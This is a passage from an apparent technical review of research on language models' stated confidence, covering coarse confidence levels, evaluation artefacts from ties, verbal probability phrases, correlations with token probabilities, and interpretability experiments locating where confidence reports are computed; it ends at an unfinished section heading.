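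According to the paper, these coarse scores still ranked cases well, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. However, this figure measures how well the scores separate cases whose true answer is yes from those whose true answer is no, so a model earns much of its score just by answering correctly. GPT-5-nano scored 0.81 to 0.83 before rescaling, when random guessing would score 0.62 to 0.66, although its confidence did not help identify which answers were wrong. Dai and Wang's AUROC figures of 0.74 to 0.88 are better evidence because they compare right answers with wrong ones. A handful of levels can evidently carry a good deal of information, even though an operator can't tune them finely.

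To get more levels, Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about every case, such as whether two sentences shared many words. They combined the ten replies into one score with a logistic regression (a statistical model that learns a weight for each input). The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the share of cases in the largest tie fell from 58% to 3%. But ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Across the whole range of thresholds, the single stated confidence gave the better trade-off between errors and coverage in 12 combinations, and the combined score did in 10. The extra questions mostly helped weak models and sometimes made strong ones worse.

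When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. In one, the ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.580, which is below chance. They conclude that the extra digits are noise, but noise in the third decimal could only reorder cases that were tied or nearly tied at two decimals. A fall this large suggests that the request also changed the leading digits or the answers themselves.

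A score can also have levels that an operator's available thresholds can't separate. In two models whose token probabilities were available, between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 99% by this measure. Sun and colleagues tested a fixed set of 200 thresholds, about half a percentage point apart, which could hardly separate these cases. For GPT-4o-mini, at most 5% of cases could be automated with an error rate of 5% or less. Recalibrating with a single temperature setting spread the scores out and raised that figure to between 63% and 75%. Recalibration didn't change the ranking of the cases, so an operator who could set the threshold to any decimal place would have had the same coverage without it.

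### How ties distort evaluation

Ties, where several answers have the same confidence level, can make a method look better than it is. One way to grade confidence is with an accuracy–rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. The score is the area under the curve. With only a few confidence levels, the curve has only a few real points, so the score depends on how the evaluator connects them.

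For example, suppose a method gives its top score to 80% of the cases and the model is right on 75% of those. Rejecting the other 20% leaves an accuracy of 75%, and no threshold can improve on it because the remaining cases all have the same score. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. A straight line between the two points has an average height of 87.5%, as if stricter thresholds would gradually remove the errors. A step stays at 75% until the end, which matches the accuracy the operator would get. The straight line therefore overstates the area by 10 percentage points (0.8 × 12.5).

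Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this choice could reverse a comparison. They tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks involving film reviews, product searches and question topics.

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | Share of scores on the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
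| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among four samples fell from first place to last. It has very few possible values, so its high ranking came mostly from the straight lines. It also fell from first to last of four methods on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several published evaluations have used straight lines, according to the paper, so some claims that sampling beats stated confidence may need rechecking.

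Clustering also affects calibration scores. Dai and Wang measured a calibration error of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty, using the same reports. A wide bin can contain reports of both 90 and 95, and if one is too low and the other too high, the errors partly cancel.

### Recovering levels from token probabilities

On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values. Rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the answers, so anyone who needed 98% accuracy had to reject another 16.1% of all the answers.

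Merdjanovska and colleagues propose to use the probabilities of all the digits that the model might have written, and not only the ones it wrote. The new confidence is a weighted average:

Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

In the invented example below, a model assigns some probability to each of three confidence reports. It prints 95 for both questions because 9 is the most likely first digit and 5 is the most likely digit after it.

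| | P(85) | P(90) | P(95) | Printed report | True weighted average | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 95 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Question B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 95 | 93.5 | 93.4 |

For question A, the tens digit is 8 with probability 0.2 and 9 with probability 0.8, which contributes 10 × (1.6 + 7.2) = 88. The units digit is harder to estimate because the model's provider normally shows probabilities only for the text the model wrote. Once the model has written a 9, the next digit is 0 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 5 with probability 0.625, which contributes 3.1. The total is 91.1, which is slightly off because the formula ignores what the model would have written after an 8. The two questions were tied at 95, and now a threshold of 92 would separate them.

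On the four real tasks, the number of different confidence values rose from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227. The area under the stepped curve increased from 0.713 to 0.736, which matched averaging four reports at about a quarter of the cost. On the film reviews, the system could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The method works only if the provider shows token probabilities. The formula also cannot handle a report of 100, which some models give most often, and it would need changing for a model that stores "95" as one token.

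This is direct evidence that a model can represent more confidence levels than it prints. The probabilities behind two reports of 95 can differ, and in these tests the differences were useful. A model's activations may contain even richer signals. The small number of printed values still limits what a reader can do with the report.

A high count does not prove that a report carries much information. The weighted reports had roughly 80 to 200 times as many values as the printed ones, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new levels must have added very little information. The count also depends on the questions. If a model gets only easy ones, a long run of 95s may be reasonable.

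### Words as a scale

Phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" also form a scale, usually a coarse one. Researchers can define the phrases in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases, each covering ten percentage points, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). In ordinary conversation nobody defines the phrases, so the scale works only if the model uses each one consistently.

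Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models for consistency. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase describing that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. A perfectly consistent model with k evenly spaced phrases would be off by an average of 25/k points, because each phrase would cover a range of 100/k points and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width. A model that ignored the phrase and always said 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

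The best model, GPT-5.5, returned 15 different numbers, and that limit alone would cause an average error of 1.7 points. Its actual average error was 4.5 points, about what a perfectly consistent scale with five or six phrases would give. Claude Opus 4.5 also returned 15 numbers, but its error was 6.6 points, equivalent to about four phrases. Four small models did worse than always answering 50. The number of phrases in a model's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to how many levels a listener can recover.

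Models also assign some phrases different probabilities than people do. In the same study, models ranked eleven common phrases in the same order as people and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in older surveys of people, and they also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. A reader may therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would assign it.

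Models find it easier to interpret confidence phrases in isolation than to use them to describe their own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* examined the phrases 13 models used when answering questions from 11 datasets. For each phrase, it averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing that phrase, measured by how often new samples agreed with each sentence. The averages were similar across phrases, even though internal confidence in individual sentences ranged from nearly 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread of these averages was only about 8% of their mean.

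The order of the phrases seemed fairly stable across datasets, in large part because the study counted "no hedge at all" as one of the phrases. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such drop. For several of these models, the verbal scale has about two dependable levels, hedged and unhedged.

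### Newer models

The detailed counts above come from older models, and the measurements on newer ones are cruder. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of financial documents and asked them 41 questions three times each, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, although 17% of them were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put 97 of its 123 answers in the same band and got 11% of the 123 wrong. Sánchez reports only bands, so these models may have made finer distinctions between 90 and 100.

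Small open models behave much like the older ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B to each of a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the reported confidence levels were below 50%, and the same few high values dominated even when the answers were wrong.

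Some results suggest that models use more of the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for whole numbers from 0 to 100. On this test, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 tracked its accuracy closely, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had almost no relation to accuracy. Jhang shows that a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, can make fine distinctions when the question calls for them. He described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that the man drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model's estimate was 2%. When Jhang asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. This is one example about an event in the world, and a model that separates 0.5% from 1% in such a case may still answer 95 when asked for its confidence in its own answer.

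## How closely stated confidence follows internal probability

A model that states its confidence using only a few levels could still report it faithfully, if it picked the level according to its internal probability. Researchers can check this by computing the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability across a set of answers. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two figures rise together in a straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. A rank correlation compares only how the two figures order the answers.

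*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal probability in 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. Internal probability was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added up to 1. The question-level correlation between the two measures averaged 0.135. With a correlation of that size, one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

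The correlation was much stronger, at 0.48, when the researchers averaged stated confidence and internal probability over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt. Much of that probably came from mixing two kinds of model. Base models have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests. The tuned models tended to have higher averages on both measures, so pooling the two groups creates a correlation. The averages correlated at 0.26 within the base models and at −0.005 within the tuned models. Anyone deciding which individual answers to check needs the question-by-question correlation.

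### Base and instruction-tuned models

| Average for each kind of model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, question by question | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two figures | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The tuned models' stated confidence was less calibrated, by a margin far too large to be chance. It did not clearly follow the token probabilities any better or worse, since the difference in correlation could be chance (p = 0.054) and the difference in distance is borderline (p = 0.044).

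The tuned models' token probabilities were also badly calibrated. These models assigned their chosen option an average probability of 0.875, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for the base models, although their accuracy was no higher. The ECE of their token probabilities was 0.286, about the same as for their stated confidence. A tuned model that reported its token probability perfectly would still have been very overconfident. The comparison with the base models is slightly imperfect because their prompts included two worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts had formatting instructions instead.

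Two further tasks, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and CoQA (questions about a passage), had free-form answers. For these, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers disagree in meaning. They sampled five answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the probability was spread over the groups. They reversed the sign, so a positive correlation means stated confidence rises as disagreement falls. Over the ten pairs of LLaMA and Mistral models they list, the correlation on TriviaQA averages 0.19 for base models and 0.40 for tuned ones. On CoQA it averages −0.03 for base models and 0.08 for tuned ones.

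The prompts may explain some of the low figures for base models. They included example answers with random confidence scores, and in one printed prompt four consecutive scores were 10, 1, 0 and 4. A base model continues patterns, so it could easily have picked up from the examples that the scores were unrelated to the answers.

Stated confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to the question. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average stated confidence was 8.43 out of 10, and its correlation with token probability was 0.27. Opening the prompt with praise raised the average to 8.81 and cut the correlation to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant remarks also raised the average, but by less. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no detectable difference.

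Stated confidence correlates weakly with internal probability partly because it clusters on a few round numbers. Between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the average correlation across the compared models fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Across all the settings, however, a wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance between stated confidence and internal probability.

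### Other models and other internal measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four larger models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on multiple-choice questions, which they answered without writing out any reasoning. The models stated their confidence as one of ten defined phrases and as a number from 0 to 100, and Kumaran compared each with recalibrated token probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) covers two models doing machine translation. The table also includes the earlier probe result from Ghosh and colleagues.

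| Study | Models | Internal measure | Correlation with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models | Token probability of the chosen option | 0.135 on average |
| Kumaran | Four models, 27 billion parameters and up where known | Recalibrated token probability | Phrases 0.17 to 0.39, numbers −0.11 to 0.51 (rank) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters | Probe predicting disagreement among samples | 0.086 (rank) |
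| *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* | Two models, translation | Token probability | −0.14 to 0.13 with one numerical method (rank) |

Some of the shortfall arises because a model's stated confidence varies with how it is asked. For GPT-4o on factual questions, the confidence stated in Kumaran's two formats correlated at 0.51. If both formats are equally noisy measures of the same underlying confidence, neither can be expected to correlate with anything else above √0.51, or about 0.71. The observed correlation between GPT-4o's stated confidence and its token probabilities was also 0.51, which is stronger than it first appears given that limit. For Gemma 3 on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the two formats correlated at only 0.03, so there was hardly a consistent stated confidence to compare with anything else.

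By contrast, *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong positive correlations between stated confidence and an internal measure in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Its internal measure is different, though. It is the total probability of tokens that tend to appear in successful reasoning, minus the total for tokens that tend to appear in failed reasoning. A model can read its own reasoning when it states a confidence, so a chain full of second thoughts could lower both the stated confidence and this measure. The two would then be linked even if the model had no access to its token probabilities.

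### How the choice of reading changes the result

Measured token probability depends on the prompt in which researchers read it. In the experiment where Kim and Kang changed only the text before each answer, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Token probability scored 0.568 when they read it after a bare question, and 0.757 when they read it in the prompt that had produced the answer. The choice of prompt therefore changed which measure scored higher on average. In eight of the 20 combinations, it reversed the ranking by more than sampling error could explain.

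Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, with everything else the same. A likely reason is that a chat model without the instruction tends to answer in a full sentence, so the probability of a bare "1869" depends heavily on whether the model would have started its answer that way. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, one with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the prompt that produced the answer gave the better ranking in only nine of 20 combinations.

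Other choices had smaller effects on ranking. Using only the first token of the answer, instead of averaging over all its tokens, changed the gap in AUROC by 0.070 after a bare question and by 0.026 in the original prompt. Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer cut the average token score in the original prompt from 0.732 to 0.273. The ranking improved slightly, but only because the scoring used the reference answer, which no deployed system would have.

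Kim and Kang also supplied the answers themselves and had the models state only the probability. On average, the models gave correct reference answers 5.6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. They gave the correct answer higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%. They weren't just repeating a stock number, since they gave answers taken from unrelated questions 18% on average. But the models' own accuracy on these questions was only about 24%, so in many cases they may have been unable to identify the right answer.

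Spelling affects the score even between two correct forms of the same answer, so ignorance doesn't explain the effect. Many TriviaQA questions have several accepted forms of the answer. The reference form scored 11.4 points higher than the first listed alternative, about twice the average gap between right and wrong answers. When the researchers supplied the alternative form, the plausible wrong answers scored 1.9 points higher than the correct ones.

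### Two small vision-language models

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models that take images as well as text, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each. He degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity. He measured internal confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer.

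SmolVLM mostly failed to state a confidence. Ferdous tried three prompts, each on five photographs, and the best prompt produced a readable number only once. He treats this as a qualitative observation, and five attempts are too few to estimate a rate. Qwen2-VL gave a readable number in all five of its trials, but its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition.

| Photographs shown to Qwen2-VL | Wrong answers, of about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
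|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The 0.92 in the first row is weak evidence because it depends entirely on where a single wrong answer fell in the ranking. The next three rows include more errors and also favour token probability, so its advantage is probably real, at least for this model and prompt. Token probability was less reliable in SmolVLM, where its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

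In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points from its level on clean photographs, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its token probability by only 6. Stated confidence was still 0.87, and the calibration error implies an average token probability of roughly 0.83. Judged only by the gap between the two, this would count as fairly faithful reporting, but it would not have helped a user, because the model was right about a fifth of the time.

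### What a high correlation leaves open

Even a strong correlation between stated confidence and internal probability would not show that stated confidence tracks small differences in that probability. In the invented example below, a model answers nine questions and states its confidence in each answer at one of three levels.

| Stated confidence | Internal probabilities of the three answers |
|---|---|
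| 70% | 55%, 60%, 65% |
| 80% | 70%, 75%, 80% |
| 90% | 85%, 90%, 95% |

The correlation is 0.95, but within each level the stated figure is the same for all three answers, so it doesn't show which has the higher internal probability. Shuffling the three probabilities in any row would leave the correlation unchanged. If the internal figures are calibrated and a user wants only answers with at least an 88% chance of being right, the 90% and 95% cases qualify and the 85% case doesn't, but no threshold on stated confidence can separate them.

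If internal probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the model sorts them into k equal levels, the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability is √(1 − 1/k²). Two levels give 0.87, and three give 0.94. A report with unlimited levels and random errors of about 10 percentage points would also give 0.94, ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%. The correlation alone therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that reports too few levels from one that makes random errors.

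The correlation also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the noisy report keeps its 10-point errors but the questions become easier, so that internal probabilities range only from 90% to 100%. The correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.28, although the model's reports are as accurate as before. This could explain some of the low correlations for tuned models, whose token probabilities were often close to 1.

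Mixing easy and hard sets of questions instead raises the correlation between stated confidence and probe readings. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and task. Recalibration pulls both towards the accuracy of that combination, so both end up high on easy tasks and low on hard ones. The pooled correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. Recalibration would therefore help very little for a user whose answers all come from one task.

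A correlation also doesn't measure whether stated confidence is consistently higher or lower than internal probability. A model that always stated 30 points less than its internal probability would still have a correlation of 1. Nor does a high correlation show that stated confidence depends on internal probability, because an obscure question could lower both separately. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that change the model's internal state or control for what can be inferred from the question alone.

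### When a mismatch is not a fault

Low agreement counts against stated confidence only if the internal probability is a good measure of whether the answer is right. Token probability often isn't, because it also depends on the choice of wording. This might partly explain the near-zero correlations in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, since most sentences have several good translations. Even if a model faithfully reported the probability of its exact wording, that wouldn't help readers judge whether the translation was good.

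Stated confidence can also reflect information that the token probability lacks. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of the answer token can be close to 1 even if doubts came up during the reasoning. Kumaran tried to avoid this by reading the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it. Even so, stated confidence ranked answers better in four of seven comparisons, and in those four, making it match the token probabilities would have made it worse. For Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for token probability.

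*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) attributes uninformative stated confidence to a "readout failure", meaning that the model has a useful signal but does not report it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* takes an intermediate position, treating both stated confidence and internal probability as imperfect readings of a richer internal state.

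For models that answer without reasoning, Kumaran's results fit the less charitable view better. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all eight combinations of model and dataset. He then removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested whether the remainder helped to identify right answers. When the models stated confidence in phrases, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. It did help to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer or withhold it, with a median of 0.64. The extra information in stated confidence was therefore about the model's readiness to commit, and would not help a user judge whether the answer is right.

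The same test is less decisive for reasoning models. It needs an internal measure that captures most of the evidence for an answer, and researchers have not agreed on one that covers a whole chain of reasoning.

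## How a confidence report is produced inside the model

Researchers test whether a model's stated confidence depends on an internal signal by changing the signal and checking whether the stated confidence changes too. To do this, they change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token. A mechanism called attention lets these updates use information from earlier tokens, but not later ones.

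Researchers use three main tools. The simplest is a probe, a classifier that reads information from the model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can also replace activations. In ablation, they overwrite an activation with an uninformative average. If the output changes, the model was probably using what they removed. In patching, they copy in an activation from another run and see whether the output becomes more like the output of that run.

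Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. To find a direction for confidence, researchers take the average activations when the model states high confidence and subtract the average activations when it states low confidence. If the model uses this direction, adding it should raise stated confidence and subtracting it should lower stated confidence.

### From the answer to the number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three tools on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. In the main experiments, the model read a trivia question, its own earlier answer, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases without reasoning. The answer, such as "1869", was followed by a line break, then the request, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon, where the model had to produce a phrase. The activations at the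 line break can't depend on the request, because the request comes later. If they carry an assessment that shapes the phrase, the model must have formed that assessment before it read the request.

Steering at the line break raised and lowered stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering had no effect one token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where the model prepares to write it.

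In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which removed the information about what the model had answered. Stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the activation at the next token recovered none of it (−1.4%).

To test whether the line break holds only the content of the answer, the researchers moved its activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, although they moved just as much unrelated content.

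Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to store its assessment of the answer at the line break and then retrieve it at the colon.

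Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route, but not the only one. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens in between could relay the information. The same pattern of storage and retrieval appeared with numerical reports, on two other sets of questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break had an effect, but ablation did not. Probes found the same information in the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could presumably get it from there.

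The experiments show that the model has formed an assessment by the end of its answer, before any request for one. They don't directly show that it does so *while* writing the answer, because the model was reading its answer back, and the prompt that first produced the answer had put the confidence instructions at the start. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens during writing, since a model processes a token the same way whether it wrote or received it, provided the preceding text is identical.

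The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The 38% may be low, since a probe with different settings explained about 75% of the variance using only those activations.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's evaluation of its answer is richer than token probability. But the 38% measures how well the activations predict the model's stated confidence, and a richer evaluation can still be a worse guide to accuracy. In the same study, average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). Kumaran's separate study of four models found a difference in the same direction.

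### Accuracy and stated confidence lie in different directions

If the report draws on a stored assessment, that assessment may not be the best one available. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked for two directions in the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: one that predicts how often the model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts, and one that predicts the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the accuracy direction correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

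The researchers compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. This is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Quantities measured along perpendicular directions can also still be correlated. For example, height and weight can be plotted on perpendicular axes even though taller people tend to weigh more.

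Miao and Ungar's further checks are therefore more informative. They found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, then removed the accuracy directions from the activations. A new probe for stated confidence still had 96% to 99% of the original probe's explanatory power. The strongest correlation they found between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions was 0.40, and in most layers the strongest was between 0.23 and 0.36. So the two signals overlap a little, and the model could state nearly the same confidence without the information that best predicts its accuracy.

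The angle also depends on the prompt and the method. When measured with differences between averages instead of probes, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name is questionable, because the joint prompt asked for the confidence rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, preparing to solve the problem could have caused the change.

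Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering lowered average stated confidence on MMLU from 49% to 19% or raised it to 88%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a different steering strength for each question. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of Mistral 7B from 0.351 to 0.033. However, the steering added the probe's estimate from outside the model, and the final figure was an average of 50 reports. The experiment shows that steering can make a model's statements follow its accuracy signal, but it doesn't show that the model can read that signal by itself.

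### Circuits that raise confidence

Stated confidence is usually too high. To find the parts of the model responsible, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on questions that the models had answered wrongly with high confidence. For each question, they replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one and measured how much the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones changed. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply and traced which connections between components accounted for the drop.

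A set of connections like this is called a circuit. This one had 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten in each model recurred across sets of questions. In the one comparison the researchers made, only about three of the ten were also in the top ten for recalling the answer.

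A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that this circuit does something broader than make models confident in their errors. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation, with four different kinds of text.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
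| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement answer was true, false or absurd. The circuit apparently raises confidence in whatever the model answered, so it may well do the same when the model is right. Other components show some sensitivity to truth. In other cases, replacing the model's answer with the right one raised confidence, and the ten most important components in those cases included none of the ten above.

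Steering the top ten components improved calibration substantially. On one set of trivia questions, it cut the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.020. Weaker steering gave a higher calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger steering had made the reports worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, an ordinary method of recalibrating the stated numbers, gave a lower calibration error than steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. Steering is more useful as evidence about where the bias comes from than as a way to remove it.

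Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a similar default towards certainty in Qwen3-4B. They used short puzzles, such as one in which a stamp is in one of three cases and the text rules out either one or two of them. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the stamp "might" be in either of the others. The researchers identified 20 features, or small units of the model's computation, that push it towards uncertain wording. Suppressing them on puzzles the model had got right reduced its correct use of uncertain wording from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty changed nothing, so the model seems to express certainty unless something overrides it.

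The researchers then strengthened the uncertainty features in the cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| How the model expresses uncertainty | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The scores hardly moved because the model gave "5" an average probability of 95% in these cases. Even if the probability of "4" rose from 5% to 30%, the model would still print "5".

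### Whether asking disturbs the state

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that asking for a rating does not change what is being rated. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this assumption for affective states (emotions and similar conditions), but not for confidence. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then followed each model through 100 conversations and asked it at every turn to rate each state from 0 to 9.

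The rating question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message from the user. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as far, so the effect wasn't specific to asking about feelings. The ratings also tracked the model's state after the question better than its state before it. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, probe readings taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings, while readings taken after it explained 13.6%.

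A rating was often more strongly associated with another state's probe than with its own. The researchers compared each rating with all four probes, and its own probe had the strongest association in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, where picking a probe at random would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Steering along a state's own direction shifted its rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were related to the states but were poor measures of any particular one.

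For these results to carry over to confidence, asking for a confidence rating would have to shift a confidence probe's reading more than an ordinary message does. The shift would also have to vary between questions, because a uniform shift would not change how the answers rank. The stated confidence would have to follow the shifted reading more closely than the stored one. The mix-up between states would carry over only if stated confidence followed a probe for something else, such as topic familiarity, at least as closely as it followed a confidence probe.

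Confidence may be more robust, because a later question can't alter the activations at the line break after an answer, and Gemma appears to retrieve its assessment from there. Martorell and Bianchi looked for a similar link back to the state before the question and found no strong evidence of one. But retrieval could still be noisy, since Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts had a correlation of only 0.63. None of the confidence experiments above compared a request for a rating with an ordinary message, so the question remains open.

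### A coarse signal or a lossy report

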